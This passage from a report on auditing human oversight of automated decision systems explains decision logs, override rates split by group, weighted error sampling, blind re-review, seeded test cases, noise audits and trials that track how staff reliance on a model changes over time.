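The EDPS takes a position between Green and the defenders of oversight. It warns against using human review to excuse a defective system, but thinks oversight can work under four conditions, which it takes from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives people a way to intervene and override it.
- They have the information they need to judge its output.
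- They have the freedom to disagree with it.
- They intend to protect the people affected.

The EDPS adds that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and apply effective oversight. Organisations would then gain less from keeping a token reviewer. They do not have to adopt the presumption, because the document offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation.

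An auditor can check the first two conditions largely at the reviewer's screen. The other two depend more on managers. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff could in theory stop an automated debt notice. But their managers set targets for the number of notices, and many staff sent notices out without checking them properly. Training staff to recognise automation bias would have done little while those targets remained. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, might have behaved similarly.

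In Poland's employment offices, by contrast, the rules gave staff more freedom than they had in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who found few overrides in such an office might suspect automation bias, but would need to see the managers' instructions before blaming the advisers.

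## How to record and test human decisions alongside model outputs

To find out why staff accept or reject a model's recommendations, and whether they are right to, an auditor needs a detailed record of each decision and several kinds of test. A count of overrides shows only how often staff reject the recommendations.

Organisations can start with the voluntary playbook for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Measure* section advises them to keep audit logs and statistics on overrides, complaints, response times and the settling of disputed cases, and to track exceptions and escalations. NIST is revising the framework behind the playbook, so this advice may change.

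The advice on overrides does not include splitting them by direction or by group. Without that split, the underwriters in the earlier example of 2,000 loan applicants would have looked fairly even-handed.

### What to put in a decision log

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan and the bank's staff approve it. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can test with it |
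|---|---|---|
| Model version and output | Version 4.2; score 41, cut-off 45; refuse | Whether errors or overrides change after an update |
| What the person saw | The score and payslips, but no bank statements | Whether they could have spotted a mistake |
| Provisional judgment, before seeing the output | Approve | How often the model changes people's minds, and whether it should |
| Final decision | Approve at 6% interest | Override rates and impact ratios |
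| Reason | Employer confirmed by phone that the gap in earnings was parental leave | Whether overrides rest on new facts |
| Time taken | 11 minutes | Whether anyone had time to read the file |
| Who escalated and who decided | Underwriter 17 escalated; manager 3 approved | How often managers overrule staff, and in which direction |
| Later outcome | No missed payments after 12 months | Whether the decision was right, if it led to a loan |

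Software can fill in most of this. The person deciding has to supply only the provisional judgment, the final decision and the reason.

Even if the bank already has the file, it needs a separate record of what the person saw, because files change. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty risk scores only because they had both the scores staff saw and the correct ones. They found that staff investigated about 30% of the families shown with the lowest scores. If the county had overwritten the faulty scores with the correct ones, many of those decisions would have looked like ordinary agreement with the tool.

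The provisional judgment takes the most work to record, because someone has to work through the file unaided. Without it, an auditor can't distinguish a reviewer who agreed with the model from one who deferred to it. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before seeing the AI's, then displays the two side by side and logs the reviewers' comments. The EDPS suggests recording a prior decision for tasks that are not urgent. A busy office could do this for a random tenth of its cases, selected by software because staff might pick the easy ones.

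Reasons are only useful if they are specific. People who must explain hundreds of decisions soon find phrases that fit any file, such as "considered all the evidence". A fixed menu of reasons can also produce false ones, as Massachusetts alleged in the Earnest case. Asking for one fact and its source helps, because an auditor can check "employer confirmed parental leave by phone" but not "strong application". The auditor should also compare a sample of reasons with the files and look for sentences that one person keeps reusing.

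If people have to give a reason only when they override the model, agreeing with it is easier. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people flagged fewer errors when they had to correct each error they flagged. The bank could ask for a reason after every override and after a random share of agreements, so that people can't count on avoiding the question by agreeing.

### Limits on who can see the log

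A log like this also lets managers monitor staff. A manager who sees that one underwriter spends 11 minutes on a file and another spends four may tell the first to hurry, which would weaken the review the log is meant to test. The bank can reduce this danger by replacing names with code numbers, giving managers results for whole teams, and banning the use of review times in pay and appraisals. It still needs a way to identify who made a decision if there is a complaint or serious error. The EDPS recommends involving workers' representatives in the design of systems for hiring and managing staff, and it would make sense to involve them in writing these rules too.

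Comparing groups requires data on characteristics such as race and sex. The bank may not have this data, applicants may not want to provide it, and EU law gives special protection to data on race and health. Underwriters might also use an applicant's race in their decisions if they can see it.

Where the law allows, the bank can ask applicants to volunteer the information, store it separately from the loan files, and let only the auditor link the two by case number. Some applicants will decline, so the auditor should check whether the result would still hold if they had fared worse than those who answered. New York doesn't require this check in hiring audits.

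### Impact ratios and overrides at every stage

With a log, an auditor can calculate an impact ratio after each step instead of only at the end. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs:

| Stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software screens applications | 500 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recruiters make a shortlist | 250 | 216 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
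| Managers hire | 50 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

No single stage falls below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.80, but the ratios multiply, so women end up 24% less likely than men to get a job. Most of the gap arises after the software has finished, so an audit of the software alone would find a ratio of 0.96 and miss most of the disparity.

These ratios are unreliable when the numbers are small. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an employer that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The ratio is 0.75, but inviting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. According to the paper, the person overseeing the system, or their supervisor, will often have to judge whether a ratio like this reflects real unfairness. A log makes that easier because it lets them combine the results of many similar vacancies. If the rates were still 30% and 40% after 1,000 women and 1,000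 men had applied, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference.

The auditor should also compare override rates by direction and group. The reasons in the log may help explain a gap, for example by showing that underwriters phoned the employers of more men than women.

Monitoring override rates can also change them. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises early advice from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Under the same advice, reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. A target for override rates would undermine both aims by encouraging unnecessary overrides.

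Staff may instead stop overriding the model because they expect to have to defend each override. Auditors can detect this by looking at provisional judgments, which staff give before they know what the model recommends. Suppose staff disagree with the model in 12% of their provisional judgments both before and after monitoring starts, but their override rate falls from 8% to 2%. Since they disagree as often as before, they have probably become more reluctant to override the model.

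### Errors in decisions that nobody overrode

Overrides are the obvious place to look for human error because each one records a disagreement. But most decisions are agreements, and even a low error rate among them can produce most of the mistakes. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose an office has the same rate of agreement:

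| | Agreements with the model | Overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 4% | 30% | 5.3% |
| Wrong decisions | 380 | 150 | 530 |

An auditor who checks only the overrides will miss 380 of the 530 errors, or 72%.

Checking all 10,000 decisions would take a lot of time, so the auditor randomly samples agreements and overrides separately and weights the results. If there is time for 600 reviews, the auditor might choose 400 agreements and 200 overrides. Each sampled agreement then represents 23.75 decisions (9,500 ÷ 400), and each sampled override represents 2.5 (500 ÷ 200).

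| | Sampled | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 400 | 16 | 23.75 | 380 |
| Overrides | 200 | 60 | 2.5 | 150 |

The estimates add up to 530. Without the weights, the auditor would report 76 errors in 600 decisions, or 12.7%, more than double the true rate.

A real sample would rarely match the true rates this closely. With these sample sizes, the total could plausibly be from about 350 to 710, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the agreements. A simple random sample of 600 decisions would estimate the total about equally well, but it would include only about 30 overrides, too few to judge how well people override.

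These figures don't justify forbidding overrides, even though 30% of overrides were wrong, compared with only 4% of agreements. If each decision is a yes or no, the model was wrong in the 350 cases where the override was right. The model alone would have made 730 errors (380 + 350), and the staff reduced this to 530. Overrides of this kind improve the overall result as long as more than half of them are right and the errors are equally serious.

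People put more thought into some agreements with a model than others. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An auditor should therefore sample refusals and approvals separately, and include extra cases that staff decided within a few seconds.

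Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* warns that AI might increase an insurer's output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while the number of reviewers stays the same, so they check a smaller share. A random sample of the same size would still measure the error rate about as precisely, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases reviewed, but more errors would go uncorrected. If 4% of decisions are wrong and staff check 100 a week, they will find about four errors either way, missing about 36 at the old volume and 196 at the new one.

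Reviewers can find more of those errors by starting with the most suspicious cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes software that rescores each candidate after replacing details linked to race, sex or age with those of the favoured group. The software flags any rejection that becomes an acceptance. In tests on public data, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

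The method tests the model, not the staff, and it misses any clue to race or sex that nobody has set it up to replace. It could still help an auditor find biased recommendations that staff accepted. The auditor would need to keep those cases separate from the random sample, because including suspicious cases would make the overall error rate look too high.

The EDPS points out that reviewers who sample decisions usually examine them after they have taken effect, and that people whose cases they don't select may never learn of a mistake. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

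### Blind re-review

The sampling example assumes that the auditor can tell which decisions were wrong. For many of the loans a bank grants, the auditor can eventually tell from whether the borrower repaid, but for refusals the auditor needs another method, such as blind re-review.

The second reviewer should have every fact the first had. An underwriter who learned from a phone call that parental leave explained a gap in earnings will look careless to a reviewer who knows only about the gap. The log should therefore record facts separately from conclusions, so that the auditor can pass on "employer confirmed parental leave" and remove "so I approved the loan".

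Many offices already require a second signature on important decisions, but the second person can often see what the first one decided. The EDPS distinguishes this from a parallel check, in which two people judge the case independently, without seeing each other's decisions.

Second reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the estimated error rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose they misjudge 5% of cases. If they re-reviewed all 9,500 agreements, they would catch 361 of the 380 wrong decisions but also reject 456 of the 9,120 correct ones, so the estimated error rate would be 8.6% instead of the true 4%. If another blind reviewer then checked every rejected decision, and the two made mistakes independently, the estimate would fall to just under 4%.

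Some cases have no agreed right answer. Two experienced moderators may disagree over whether a post is satire without either being wrong. An auditor can still compare how often second reviewers agree with each other and how often they agree with the original moderator. If they agree with each other on 80% of posts and with the moderator on 79%, the moderator is doing about as well as the reviewers, and the rule may need clarifying. If they agree with the moderator on only 60%, the moderator probably needs more training or is applying a different standard.

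### Seeded cases with known answers

An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding invented cases to the queue. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals. Screeners find out immediately whether they spotted each one, so the test also trains them.

A bank could create loan applications with clear answers and attach model recommendations that are sometimes wrong. The errors should include recommendations to approve bad loans and to refuse good ones, since staff may catch one kind more easily than the other. The bank could also send different underwriters the same application under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, to test for discrimination without collecting data on real applicants. This method avoids the problem of selective labels because the auditor knows the right answer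 even when an underwriter refuses the loan.

ICO's *Human review* similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. It also recommends logging what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions.

The invented cases have to be as difficult as real ones. If every planted error is a misplaced decimal point, underwriters will score well and may still miss a subtly forged payslip. Each underwriter also usually sees too few planted errors to be graded individually. One who catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The combined results for a team of 30 would be much more informative.

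Staff should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones. If they aren't told, the first person to discover one may reasonably feel that the employer was trying to trap them. The bank also has to remove the test cases from its ordinary statistics.

### The noise audit

Giving the same case to several people reveals a different problem, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call *noise*, meaning unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Their book recommends a "noise audit". In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explains that an organisation gives a realistic case to employees who do the same job, asks each for a precise answer, such as a price, and measures how much the answers vary.

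strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports the results from an insurance company. When underwriters priced identical policies, the median difference was 55%. This is roughly the gap between quotes of $10,000 and $17,600, measured against their average. Among employees who decided how much to pay on identical claims, it was 43%. When the authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

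A noise audit does not require a right answer. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default, and three underwriters estimate it at 6%, 12% and 18%. Their average is 12%, so as a group they are biased by 2 percentage points. Kahneman measures the overall error with this equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The errors are −4, 2 and 8 points, so the mean squared error is (16 + 4 + 64) ÷ 3 = 28. The bias is the average error, 2 points, and contributes 2² = 4. The noise contributes the other 24, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean of 12%: (36 + 0 + 36) ÷ 3. An auditor who didn't know the true risk could still calculate the noise's contribution, but not the bias's.

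The pattern of the answers suggests what to do about them. If one underwriter quotes high prices for everything, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call *level noise*, the office may need a shared scale. If one underwriter quotes more for restaurants and another quotes more for garages, they are weighing particular facts differently, which is *pattern noise*. If the same person prices the same file differently a month later, that is *occasion noise*, which an auditor can measure by repeating some of the cases.

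Agreement can also be misleading, because underwriters who share a prejudice or all copy the model will produce little noise. The audit is therefore worth running both with and without the model's output. If showing the output makes the answers more alike, the auditor should use seeded cases to check whether they are also more accurate.

The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* advises having participants work at the same time but separately, and keeping their answers anonymous. Anonymity makes the exercise less threatening than a permanent log, since managers can't use the answers against anyone. *Noise Audit* also recommends describing the exercise to participants as a "decision making study". That is reasonable if the aim is to keep them from trying to guess the usual answer, but the organisation should explain the purpose afterwards.

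People may still resist the changes that follow. Kahneman noted that when US sentencing guidelines stopped being mandatory, the variation between judges returned to roughly its earlier level, and the judges were happier. He thought staff would accept more disciplined methods only if they saw them as a help in their work. He also limited the idea to organisations that want to speak "with one voice", since in other fields, such as film reviewing, nobody wants everyone to agree.

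### Random assignment and small caseloads

To compare people on their real work, an organisation should assign cases at random among those on the same shift. The study of bail judges relied on court rotas that were close to random, but an employer can program its queue to assign cases randomly.

Even with random assignment, override rates based on small numbers of files vary by chance. Suppose 20 underwriters each handle 200 files and all have the same underlying override rate of 10%. Most of their observed rates will fall between about 6% and 14%, and at least one will probably fall outside that range. Ranking these underwriters by override rate would reflect only chance. An unusual rate is a good reason to look at someone's files, but not to discipline them.

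### The model alone, the person alone and both together

Provisional judgments allow an auditor to compare three ways of deciding the same cases. Suppose blind re-review has established the right answers to 1,000 yes-or-no cases:

| Before the person saw the output | Cases | Person switched to the model's answer | Final decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | – | 0 |
| Model right, person wrong | 110 | 80 | 30 |
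| Model wrong, person right | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 40 | – | 40 |

The person alone would have made 150 mistakes and the model alone 100. Together they also made 100, so the human review added work without improving on the model's accuracy. Seeing the model's output led the person to correct 80 mistakes but also to abandon 30 right answers. In a log of only final decisions, those 30 cases would look like any other agreement between the person and the model. If training could halve that number, the two together would make 85 mistakes, fewer than the model alone.

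Making a provisional judgment differs slightly from deciding alone. Someone who knows the model's answer is coming may put in less effort or stick to their first answer out of pride. The auditor should therefore hide the output completely in some randomly chosen cases, but still log the model's recommendation.

### How people change as they get used to a model

A comparison made in the first week may no longer hold after six months, because people may come to trust a model too much, learn to ignore it, or get better at telling when it is wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

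They propose measuring four effects. Suppose these are the shares of correct decisions in the same month:

| Experience with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 86% |
| Has used it for six months | 82% |
| Used it for six months, then lost it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain from using the model for the first time, here 6 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here a loss of 4 points. Adding the two gives the *global effect*, a gain of 2 points. The *skilling effect* compares people who have lost the model with people who never had it. The loss of 4 points here suggests that using the model has made people worse at deciding without it. Researchers who measured only the global effect would conclude that the model helps a little, and would miss both the fading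 benefit and the loss of skill.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four. It randomly assigns some people to have the model throughout and others never to have it. Others gain access at different dates, and the rest start with the model and lose it at different dates. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules, so it needs at least ten people.

Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether to show the output. Everyone then sees the model some of the time, so nobody's behaviour shows what they would do if they always or never had it. The double wedge avoids this bias, but it needs more staff to estimate the global effect as precisely. It also assumes that the model stays the same and that colleagues don't influence one another's decisions. In an office where people discuss cases, it would be safer to assign whole teams to each schedule.

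Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out why a benefit has faded. The log would also help, because staff who have come to rely on the model too much will override it less often than before, while those who have begun to ignore it will override it more.

### Who should run the tests, and whether logging helps

Someone deciding a single case can't easily notice a pattern across thousands of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight of a hiring system into three layers. One group looks for problems with individual applicants, such as a video in which the software may have misunderstood an accent. Another monitors how suitability ratings differ between groups of applicants over time. A compliance team judges whether the reported problems really are unfair. Each layer reports to the others, so a recruiter's complaint about one video can prompt a check of all applicants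 with that accent.

Few audits have examined the human step in practice. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on auditing how AI systems work as a whole, including how they fit into the places that use them. Only four of the 58 (6.9%) assessed oversight, meaning whether someone clearly has the authority to decide and uses it. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and most audits lacked an independent outside auditor. The review's search ended in November 2024.

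A log can help an auditor find bad decisions without making the decisions any better. NIST and the ICO recommend keeping one, but their advice is not the result of an experiment. Research cited by the EDPS gives some support for using the results in training, because people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. This is evidence for showing staff the model's mistakes, and only indirectly for recording their decisions.

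An organisation could test the log itself by introducing it in half of its teams, chosen at random, and giving every team the same seeded cases. If the teams with the log caught more planted errors without rejecting more sound recommendations, the log would be worth extending to the rest. If they only took longer and overrode the model less often, the organisation could shorten the form or ask for reasons in fewer cases before testing it again.
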